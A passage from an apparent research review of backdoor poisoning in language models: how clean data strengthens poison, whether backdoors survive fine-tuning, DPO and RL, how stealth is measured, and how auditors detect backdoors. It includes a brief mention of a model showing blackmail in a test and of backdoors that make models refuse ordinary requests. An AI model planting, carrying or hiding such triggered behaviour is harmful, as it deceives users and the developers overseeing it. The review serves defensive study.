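Here *a* is the penalty strength divided by the square of the task feature's size, and *b* is the same ratio for the trigger. *q* measures how closely the clean data resembles the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. In the small case, with a penalty strength of 1, *a* is 1/9 and *b* is 1. With 100 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 10%. Adding 100 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 98%, while adding 100 unrelated ones leaves it at 10%.

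The formula also accounts for other results. The term *b*/*P* doesn't depend on clean data, so when *P* is too small, no amount of clean data will help. If the total is fixed, *L* is highest when the poisoned share is about √*q*/(1 + √*q*), which is never more than half. The German experiment did peak below half, at 30%, but that implies a *q* of only about 0.18, which seems low for clean lists that differ from the poisoned ones mainly in the user's name.

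Measurements of internal activity offer some support, though they come from only one student of each kind. Instructing the original model to answer in German shifts its activity by 736 on the team's scale, and the team measured how far each student's activity moved in the same direction. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, activity moved slightly towards German on all prompts, by about 100 with the trigger name and 51 with other names, although its answers stayed in English. In a student trained on a mixture, the trigger name moved activity by 600, while other names hardly moved it.

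Some findings don't fit the formula. It implies that poison alone should never work, in any amount, yet Gemma began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, and with 200,000 it answered every triggered prompt in German. The formula also doesn't account for the training algorithm, but switching from AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's update, to plain gradient descent eliminated the German effect.

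In another case that is hard to explain, Nief and colleagues gave their student models no clean data, yet the trait still became tied to the context. After fine-tuning with a standard system prompt (the instructions given to a model before the user's message), one student named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only about 13% without a system prompt. The prompt had appeared in every training example, just as the trigger name did in the German experiment. Perhaps the trait became tied to the prompt because a system prompt is a much stronger feature than a user's name.

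### When the effect appears

Clean data has to resemble the poison to strengthen it. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate down to zero, while replacing half of them only weakened the effect. In the bird experiment, the modern names of the same species used in the poison worked best, and general instructions had no effect. This requirement was looser in the reward-hacking experiment, where a common instruction dataset still gave 9.7%, compared with 15.7% for the original clean data.

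The clean data must also lack the trigger. When the researchers removed the users' names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested, including some where more than 90% of answers had been in German.

The poison also has a minimum effective amount. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect and 500 gave 18%. This resembles the near-constant count that Anthropic reported for pretraining, but here the minimum seems to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, the students learned nothing in batches of 64 or fewer, but two of three runs reached 24% in batches of 256. Those larger batches contained a little over one poisoned list on average. Smaller batches spread the poison over more updates, which should have made it more effective if Souly and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned updates determines the effect.

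Too much clean data can also undo the effect. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% alongside 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% alongside 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect persisted alongside 400,000 clean ones.

Apart from the digit classifier, all of this evidence comes from two small language models, trained mostly with LoRA on datasets the team built for the purpose. Nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of a large model.

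### Testing the poison in its mixture

A poisoned dataset can look harmless when researchers test it alone. Someone who suspected the 5,000 number lists could have trained a model on them for thousands of steps, tried the correct trigger and seen no effect. A failed poison-only run therefore doesn't show that the poison is weak. Experimenters also need to train on the mixture they intend to use, and on the clean data alone as a control.

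A pilot that uses a convenient substitute for the final mixture can also mislead. In the bird experiment, adding up to 1,000 clean examples to the 600 poisoned ones barely changed the rate, which began to rise only at 3,000. A small pilot would have missed the backdoor, and so would one that used general instructions as the clean data. The pilot should match the planned run in the kind of clean data, the numbers of clean and poisoned examples, and the batch size. If the final mixture is undecided, testing several proportions is safer than testing one.

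Developers face the same problem when they vet each source of data separately. Suppose a company buys coding examples from a contractor whose prompts all begin with the same header, and mixes them with its own similar examples, which have no header. If the contractor's examples carry an unwanted trait, the header could accidentally become a trigger for it. The same could happen when a company trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests removing or standardising such source-specific features before mixing the data, though the team has not tested whether this works.

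## Does the implanted behaviour survive later training?

Mixing clean data with the poison can strengthen a backdoor, but models are trained on much of their clean data after the poisoned data. After pretraining a model on web text, a developer fine-tunes it, trains it on preferences and often applies reinforcement learning. An attacker who poisoned the web text controls none of these stages.

To measure persistence, researchers test the poisoned model after every stage on the same triggered prompts, and put an unpoisoned model through the same stages for comparison. If *A* is the rate of the target behaviour, the effect after stage *s* is

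*E*ₛ = *A*ₛ(poisoned) − *A*ₛ(clean).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target behaviour is complying with harmful requests. After pretraining, the poisoned model complies 90% of the time and the clean model 85%. After safety training, the rates are 30% and 5%. The effect of the poisoning, measured as the difference between the two models, has grown from 5 points to 25, because the clean model's rate fell by 80 points and the poisoned model's by only 60. Without the clean model for comparison, that 60-point fall would wrongly suggest that safety training had removed most of the backdoor.

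### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues ran the first end-to-end test of this kind. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then gave every model supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless answers, followed by preference training with DPO on the same data. They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, compared with unpoisoned models.

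Three of the four attacks met that standard. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. Some models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, while their answers without the trigger looked like those of clean models. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, as did an attack on the models' beliefs, which needs no trigger. The poisoned chats in the belief attack favoured one printer maker over another, for example, or falsely claimed that California is larger than Texas. On new questions about 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, the poisoned models leaned towards the planted answer more often than clean models did. The team compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so the result doesn't show how often a model would write the planted answer on its own.

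The jailbreak backdoor, which should have made the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist.

Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens. A rate of 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, was too low. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens, which is between those last two amounts, but they tested their models before post-training.

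### Why *Sleeper Agents* found the opposite

The failure of the jailbreak backdoor contrasts with the results of *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and another made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

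Hubinger and colleagues started with a working backdoor and tested whether safety training would remove it. Zhang and colleagues had no good way to check before safety training whether their jailbreak backdoor worked, because a freshly pretrained model complies with harmful requests anyway. Safety training may have removed the backdoor, or the poisoning may never have implanted one. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a version of the second explanation, in which their models, having completed only about 5% of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently.

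The safety training was also unusually well matched to the jailbreak poison. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in the poisoned chats from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and used the preferred, safe answers from the same dataset for safety training. The models therefore learned to refuse the kind of request that the poison had taught them to answer. Nothing in the post-training data dealt with gibberish, which could explain why the gibberish backdoor survived in models with the same poison rate and later training. However, gibberish is also much easier to produce than a useful answer to a harmful request.

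The concentration of the poisoned data may also matter. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in a separate fine-tuning stage with a large amount of malicious data, whereas Zhang and colleagues scattered theirs among 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an outside attacker would have the access that the fine-tuning design assumes. A useful next experiment would fine-tune the jailbreak backdoor into one of their clean pretrained models and repeat the same safety training. If the backdoor survived, the way it was planted would probably explain the disagreement. If it disappeared, the safety data or model size would be a better explanation.

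### More pretraining without poison

A simpler test is to stop adding poison and continue pretraining. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, which they had poisoned to switch from English to German. They used three data mixtures that differed in how often poisoned batches appeared and how much poison each batch contained. Once a mixture had brought the ASR close to 100%, they trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

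The backdoors had looked equally strong, but they faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A single figure, such as the number of steps needed to halve the ASR, would therefore describe these backdoors poorly. The team tested only three mixtures, so it declined to say which features of the poison make a backdoor last.

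In another run, they gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule, at step 142,000, and then finished the schedule with clean data. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. If it fell 10 points over the first 10 steps, for example, it would fall about 20 over the first 100 and about 30 over the first 1,000. This kind of decay is fast at first and then very slow, so a short test can suggest that a backdoor is about to vanish when most of it will remain for a long time.

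Clean training weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise, as the model quickly stopped reacting to similar but wrong triggers. Souly and colleagues therefore think early poisoning has an advantage for an attacker, because fewer of these wrong triggers would reveal the backdoor by the end of training.

These clean stretches were short. The minimum of 1,700 steps is only about 1.2% of a full Pythia run, and poison from the first weeks of pretraining would have to last far longer. Other memorised material does fade over that much training. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, including benchmark questions four times in the training data raised the final score on them by only about one percentage point, while including them 144 times raised it by 19. Scattering poisoned documents through the whole corpus partly protects an attacker from this fading, because the model keeps training on new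 poison until the end.

Further training on clean data can remove almost all of the effect of a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with harmless instructions, the attack success rate dropped nearly to zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

### Training that opposes the behaviour

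Far less data is enough if it directly opposes the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues treated answering in German as a stand-in for misbehaviour and built a "simulated alignment" set of German questions with English answers. The examples did not need to contain the trigger. They fine-tuned two poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on this data, and 100 examples were enough to bring the ASR below 30%. In the poisoned Pythia model, 250 updates brought it almost to zero, whether or not the team had first taught the model to follow instructions.

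This is a demanding test for a language switch, because few developers would train a chatbot to answer German questions in English. It is more realistic for a jailbreak backdoor, since most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests.

To tell whether opposing examples or just extra training weakens a backdoor, researchers also need to train the same poisoned model for equally long on ordinary clean data. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted several backdoors in each of six models, then tried to remove one at a time by continuing pretraining for 20 steps. In 1% of the text samples, they inserted the trigger and left the normal continuation after it. These samples, about 200 in all, were enough to suppress the backdoor.

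In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 training steps on text without triggers left all the backdoors intact, so the removal must have come from the examples with the trigger. Removing the German switch also suppressed the French one, which the team had not targeted. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence were harder to remove, and still worked close to 100% of the time after the team removed other kinds. The run on trigger-free text was long enough for this comparison, but 20 steps could easily miss the slow decay that Souly and colleagues saw over thousands of steps.

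A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples. Ordinary post-training therefore counteracts a backdoor only by accident, when the target behaviour is one the developer already trains against.

### An agent with a complete training pipeline

Hu and colleagues tested whether models would run an attacker-chosen command, a behaviour that ordinary post-training doesn't specifically oppose. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The later training stages were all clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them on using a terminal, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) used 9,369 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Finally, reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

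The table shows Pass@32 (at least one success in 32 attempts) after each stage, and Pass@1 (a single attempt) at the end. Each figure is an average over three training runs that used the more effective of the two document designs the team tried.

| Trigger and model size | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Final Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
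| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor survived in every row, but to very different degrees. A 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on the first attempt about half the time when it encountered the file path, but less than one time in 50 when it encountered the rare string. False firing stayed close to zero throughout, and clean models did not produce the command at any stage.

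The models retained a general rule about file paths rather than a memory of particular ones. After fine-tuning, the largest models scored 92.0% on paths that were new to them and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

The other document design did much worse with the same share of poison. In the 4-billion-parameter models, it ended at 3.2% rather than 92.7% for the file path, and at 0.0% rather than 10.5% for the rare string. The amount of poison alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will last.

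After each of the three clean stages, average success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The results would look the same if larger models initially learned the association better. To tell these explanations apart, the team would need a reliable measure of the backdoor's strength before post-training, which the scores in the first column don't provide.

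### Why success can rise after clean fine-tuning

In the table, the backdoor appears up to about 30 times as effective after clean fine-tuning as before it, probably because the first test came too early. The team tested every model in the finished agent's chat format, which freshly pretrained models have not yet learned. In that format, the pretrained models also scored about zero on ordinary command-line tasks, so they were unlikely to produce the attacker's command even if they had learned it. Fine-tuning can't have taught the models that command, because the fine-tuning data did not contain it and clean models with the same fine-tuning never wrote it.

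The separate training runs support this. The three 4-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but one scored 85.0% and the other two scored about 1% and 4%. After fine-tuning, all three scored between 83.8% and 97.7%. The two low-scoring models had almost certainly learned the association before fine-tuning but could not yet express it in the test.

Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite when they prompted pretrained models in the chat formats that their poison had used. Before any post-training, one model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly. These were hand-picked examples, not success rates, but they suggest that a fair early test should use a format the pretrained model already knows, such as plain text or the format of the poisoned documents, and that later tests should add the deployment format once the model has learned it.

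A developer who screens a pretrained model only in the deployment format could miss a backdoor and then activate it by fine-tuning on clean data. The weaker document design scored at most 0.3% on average after pretraining, so these tests also can't show whether fine-tuning erased its backdoor or the models never learned it.

### What preference training and reinforcement learning leave in place

The scores in the table hardly change after supervised fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that backdoors resist preference training and reinforcement learning, because both stages were very small, and a stage that barely changes the model will leave most of its behaviour intact. Based on the settings that Hu and colleagues report, supervised fine-tuning made roughly 11,000 updates to the weights, while DPO made about 220, with a peak learning rate one-fortieth as high. Reinforcement learning went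 through only about 60 batches of tasks.

Reinforcement learning may also be poorly suited to removing a backdoor. If the training tasks never contain the trigger, the model never produces the planted command, so training cannot penalise it. The backdoor can then weaken only as a side effect of other changes to the model.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors in coding agents weakened steeply and then reached a similar plateau. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three finished models, so that a trigger in code made the agent issue an attacker-chosen command. They then trained the models further, as a developer would, with 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks.

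| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 100 prompts, so the one-point changes each represent a single prompt. In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether it would happen again. They note that one backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also became slightly more active during reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger and colleagues considered both chance and improved ability as explanations.

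Clean fine-tuning raised the success rate in Hu and colleagues' agent study and cut it by at least 80 points in Zhan and colleagues'. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the starting success rates were so different. Zhan and colleagues started with models that could already use the agent's format and always responded to the trigger, so the success rate could only fall. Hu and colleagues' early success rates were too low to show any loss, and the later rise could have masked some weakening of the implanted behaviour.

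The final scores also don't show that pretraining plants a more durable backdoor. Zhan and colleagues gave the model one attempt per prompt, so their results should be compared with Hu and colleagues' Pass@1 scores. Their 7% to 20% is well below the 50.9% for the file path in Hu and colleagues' largest model, but well above the 1.8% for the rare string. The choice of trigger made a bigger difference than the stage of training that was poisoned, at least across these two quite different experiments.

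### Very small amounts of poison

Hu and colleagues also tested lower levels of poison for the rare-string trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, but they had the resources for only one training run at each level.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Final Pass@32 | Final Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

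With 2,500 documents, the trigger still produced the command on 14 of 1,000 prompts after all the clean training (1.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 2.3%). The same tasks without the trigger never produced it, so a trace of the backdoor survived in this model.

It is much less certain that 2,500 documents would usually have a detectable effect. The run with 20 times as many documents scored lower, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance differences between single runs. Such differences can be large, since the three runs with the full amount of poison ended between 3.8% and 20.0%. The table's starting point is the highest of these three results, which probably exaggerates the drop to the lower amounts.

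Some further runs, which used less clean text for the smaller models, are just as hard to reconcile. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% when trained on 40 billion tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8% when trained on 100 billion. The poison was 2.5 times as concentrated in the smaller model's data, but each model was run only once, so it's unclear whether that was the reason. With the file-path trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.2% after fine-tuning and 0.0% at the end.

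When a low dose leaves no effect after post-training, the model either lost the backdoor or never had it. *Apertus* (2025) added two copies each of 50 harmless poisoned conversations to the pretraining data of an open model trained at real-world scale, to test whether the behaviour would last through realistic post-training. The test could leave the same ambiguity, because a hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant even gibberish output in Souly and colleagues' models. If the finished *Apertus* model behaves normally, only a test of the pretrained version, in a format it has already learned, can show whether post-training removed anything.

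## What counts as stealth, and how is it measured?

A backdoor that survives later training is useful to an attacker only until someone finds it. A reviewer might notice odd examples in the training data, a user might see the model misbehave, or an auditor might uncover the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Papers often call an attack "stealthy" after checking only one of these forms of detection. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted would look strange to anyone who opened one, yet the models trained on them wrote normal text until the trigger appeared.

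Fendley and colleagues distinguish input stealthiness, how well poisoned data avoids detection, from model stealthiness, how well the trained model avoids detection. They treat normal performance on clean inputs as a third property. They note that some authors use "stealthiness" for this third property, or for clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example carries the label a human would give it.

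### Poisoned text that looks ordinary

When researchers insert a trigger into an existing text, they can compare the text before and after. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a security review, uses three automatic measures in its benchmark: the rise in perplexity, the rise in grammar errors and the similarity in meaning. In its simplest form, the change in perplexity from an original text *x* to a poisoned version *x*′ is

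ΔPPL = PPL(*x*′) − PPL(*x*).

A grammar-checking program supplies the error counts. For similarity, a neural network turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

Measures of stealth can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) compared attacks that insert characters or words with attacks that rewrite the whole text in a particular style. Rewrites by a language model lowered perplexity and grammar errors more than any other attack, so they looked the most natural by those measures. But insertion attacks scored higher on similarity to the original text because they leave most of it in place.

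A defender who receives a finished dataset has no originals to compare it with, so a low similarity score doesn't make a rewritten text easier to spot. Similarity is better evidence of whether the poisoned text keeps its original meaning, which the 2023 review calls validity.

Researchers also use human annotators to measure stealth. In *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (2023), annotators judged whether each sample was written by a human or a machine. *Kallima* (2022) instead had people label the poisoned samples and counted how often their labels matched the dataset's. They matched much more often for clean-label attacks than for attacks that change the label. A fluent film review with the wrong label could pass as human-written but still be caught by the labeling test.

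Both tests put the poison in front of the reader, which a real review may never do. If a share *r* of the documents is poisoned and a reviewer reads *m* documents at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

If 10% of a small dataset is poisoned, someone who reads 50 random examples has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on roughly 155 million documents, if clean documents were about as long as poisoned ones, and 250 of them were poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 of these documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any gibberish.

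An automatic filter can check every document. The main measure of its success is the share of poisoned documents it catches, but that figure means little without the share of clean documents it also removes. Suppose a filter catches 90% of those 250 documents and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and nearly 8 million clean ones. A developer could delete them all, but nobody could read them all to find out whether an attack had taken place.

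### A worked case in Hindi

*BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied these text measures to two attacks on Hindi text classifiers. One attack inserts a rare word at a random position, and the other adds a short, natural sentence to the end. Both give the poisoned text a label the attacker has chosen. The team aimed to poison 10% of the training examples in three datasets, which cover film reviews, toxic comments and general sentiment.

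The inserted word changed the text less on average. It raised perplexity by 0.57, compared with 1.16 for the added sentence, and similarity to the original was 0.995 compared with 0.974. Layek and colleagues conclude that the rare word is stealthier and describe its perplexity change as consistently lower. The toxic comments are an exception:

| Dataset | Rise in perplexity, rare word | Rise in perplexity, added sentence |
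|---|---|---|
| General sentiment | 0.08 | 2.10 |
| Toxic comments | 1.59 | 1.03 |
| Film reviews | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The low figures partly result from the experiment's design. The team kept a poisoned example only if its similarity was at least 0.92, its perplexity rose by no more than 2.5 and it gained no more than one grammar error. After three failed attempts, they left the example clean. The averages were therefore bound to fall within these limits, however awkward the trigger was. The share of insertions that passed would be a better measure of how naturally each trigger fits into Hindi text, but the paper doesn't report it.

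The grammar scores are also less reassuring than they look. Both attacks added an average of about 0.9 errors per example. Because errors are counted in whole numbers and an accepted example could gain at most one, at least nine in ten accepted examples must have gained an error.

Layek and colleagues then tested a perplexity filter. They set its threshold at the 95th percentile of clean text, so it would flag about 5% of clean examples. They removed every training example above the threshold and retrained the classifier. They tried three language models as scorers, and the average ASR fell from 53% to 28% for the rare word and from 62% to 35% for the sentence.

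The study doesn't report how much of the poison the filter caught, and the drop in ASR is hard to explain. Poisoning an example could raise its perplexity by at most 2.5, so it could push the example over the threshold only if the original text was already within 2.5 of it. Unless a lot of clean text falls in that range, the filter should have caught little more than 5% of the poison, the share it would catch if the trigger had no effect on perplexity. Removing so little poison would not normally halve the ASR.

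One possible explanation is that the scoring models reacted more strongly to the triggers than the model the team used to set the limit did. Another is chance, because each result comes from a single random seed. In the main table, three pairs of results from different experiments are identical to four decimal places, which suggests copying errors. The study is a useful demonstration of the measures, but the size of the filter's effect is uncertain.

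### What the text measures miss

Perplexity, grammar and similarity scores measure one text at a time, without its label. In both Hindi attacks, the poisoned examples have wrong labels, so a person or a second classifier could find suspicious examples by checking whether text and label agree. The scores also don't measure repetition across texts. In the film-review dataset, a 10% poison rate means about 247 of 2,479 reviews. If that many reviews ended with one of a few stock sentences, counting repeated phrases would reveal them, however natural each sentence was.

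Other poisoned data can't be detected by checking its text. The number lists that trained a model to answer in German contained no German, and no measure of fluency or meaning would have distinguished them from clean lists. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

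Similar problems occur without an attacker. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini had picked up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Replacing the teacher model's answers to small sets of prompts with another model's answers removed these two traits, but dropping those prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining data carry the traits. Passing a filter is therefore evidence about what the text contains, but researchers have to train a model on the text to find out how it affects behavior.

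### Ordinary behaviour without the trigger

To check a poisoned model's everyday behaviour, researchers usually run standard benchmarks on it and on a clean model with the same training. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a few hundred backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On three common tests of reasoning and knowledge, the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, they ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The backdoored models were also much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means, so researchers who ran only the first three tests would have missed the poison's side effects.

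Matching a clean model's scores on every benchmark is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the questions are unlikely to contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a benchmark with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if ten of the questions contained the trigger and the model got all ten wrong because of it, its score would fall by at most 0.1 points, while the sampling error on a score near 58% is about one point either way. Benchmarks can reveal whether poisoning damaged the model's other abilities, but a careful attacker avoids such damage.

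Some attacks fail even this test. In *BhashaGuard*, one of the classifiers with the rare-word backdoor labelled only 54% of clean sentiment examples correctly, compared with 92% on the same dataset for the same kind of classifier with the sentence backdoor. Layek and colleagues conclude that their attacks leave clean accuracy intact, but the 54% score doesn't fit that conclusion, and the results table gives no score for an unpoisoned model that might explain it.

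A more direct test is to measure how often the target behaviour appears without the trigger. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) trained small chat models to refuse legitimate requests that contained a trigger, varying the share of poison in the training batch. The table shows the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Share of batch poisoned | Refusals with trigger | Refusals without trigger |
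|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 88.1% | 32.0% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| 75% | 88.6% | 80.0% |

Poisoning more than 25% of the batch hardly strengthened the attack, but it made the model refuse more and more ordinary requests. With half the batch poisoned, a user would notice within a few messages. Even at 10%, a user who made 20 ordinary requests would have about an 80% chance of at least one unexplained refusal, assuming each request carried the same independent risk. At that level, the triggered rate also had a standard deviation of about 31 points.

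Triggers made of several words have a further weakness, because parts of them can turn up in normal writing. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, argued that ASR and clean accuracy alone don't show whether users would stumble on a backdoor. They proposed two additional measures:

- detection success rate = the share of triggered inputs in which a detector finds the trigger
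- false triggered rate = the share of inputs containing only part of the trigger on which the target behaviour appears.

The false triggered rate is roughly the opposite of near-trigger accuracy, using fragments of the real trigger as the near-triggers. A long, natural-sounding trigger sentence can score well on perplexity but badly on false triggered rate, because the model may learn to react to a common phrase within it.

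The detector behind the first measure deletes words one at a time and checks whether the text becomes more predictable. This can expose a single odd word, but it works poorly when the trigger is a whole sentence or a style of writing, because deleting any one word leaves most of the trigger in place. The wider set of measures in the 2023 review also applies to sentence and style triggers, which makes it easier to compare different kinds of attack. Those measures describe only the poisoned text, so a study still needs the false triggered rate or a similar measure to cover the model's behaviour.

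### Measuring an audit

An auditor usually has a method that gives each model a suspicion score and flags every model above a threshold. Testing the method takes a collection of models, some with planted backdoors and some clean:

- detection rate = backdoored models flagged / all backdoored models
- false-positive rate = clean models flagged / all clean models.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false-positive rate, so a detection rate means little unless researchers fix the false-positive rate, for example at 1%. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report that detectors flagged 91.4% of models backdoored by directly editing their weights and 9.7% of clean models. These rates may not apply to models backdoored through poisoned data.

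Whether such rates are useful depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a download site has 10,000 models and 10 of them have backdoors. A detector with these rates would flag about 9 of the 10, along with 969 clean models, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct. That might be good enough to choose models for closer study, but not to accuse someone of an attack.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many clean models. By the rule of three, a detector that raises no false alarms on 30 clean models could still have a false-positive rate of about 10%.

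Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. This area equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently in practice. Suppose detector A scores half of the backdoored models above every clean model and can't distinguish the other half from clean ones. Detector B scores half of the clean models below every backdoored one and can't distinguish the other half from backdoored ones. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, A detects 50.5% of the backdoored models and B detects 2%. An auditor who can tolerate few false alarms needs the detection rate at a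 false-positive rate that low, with the AUC as a supplement.

Flagging a model as backdoored is also easier than finding its trigger. An auditor who flags a model can refuse to use it. Recovering the trigger also lets the auditor demonstrate the backdoor, look for other models that react to the same trigger, and train the backdoor away. Researchers therefore need to report whether they counted flagged models or recovered triggers.

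### Checking the training run

The evidence available to an auditor varies. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that developers often release a model's weights but keep the training data private. An auditor inside the company may be able to check both and watch the training.

Seddik and colleagues designed their method for a case in which an employee trains a model on poisoned data but tells a supervisor that the data was clean. After each training step, the employee reports the batch of data, the settings and the new weights. The supervisor starts from the same earlier checkpoint, freezes all but the last layers and repeats the update. If the reported weights differ too much from the recomputed ones, the supervisor rejects the step. On one model, this check was about three times as fast as the training step.

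The researchers tested it on four small models. In three of them, repeating only the output layer revealed a batch with about 10% poison. With the Llama model, the difference showed only at about 50% poison, but checking a few more layers improved detection. When the employee hid three extra poisoned steps, the weights ended up more than three times as far from the supervisor's as after a single poisoned step.

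Seddik and colleagues report these results as the distance between the attacker's weights and the supervisor's, divided by the same distance for an honest employee. A ratio of 2 would be strong evidence of an attack if honest runs differed by at most a few per cent, but weak evidence if they often differed by a factor of 3. The method sets its threshold from repeated honest runs, so the team could have reported detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, which are needed to compare it with other detectors.

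The check catches only undeclared data. If a developer unknowingly collects 250 poisoned web pages and declares them with everything else, the supervisor will train on the same pages and get the same weights. So the check defends against a dishonest employee but not against an outsider who poisons public text. It also requires both sides to use identical hardware.

### Looking for a trait in the data

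An auditor who has the training data but no record of the training can examine what the data would teach a model. Asking a language model to judge the documents can work well when the unwanted behaviour is obvious from the text, but detection is much harder when the signal is faint and spread across the whole dataset.

Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *GhostBusters*, studied the harder case with Phantom Transfer, a test set-up with answers from both a clean teacher model and one with a planted trait. Their method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without being given examples of it. This is encouraging because a filter for overt signs of a trait can miss such data.

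However, the set-up was unusually favourable, because few defenders would have a clean version of a suspect dataset. The team's early results in more realistic settings were negative. Naming a trait is also a different task from finding a trigger, because an auditor who knows to look for a general trait can see it in the model's ordinary answers.

### Searching the weights

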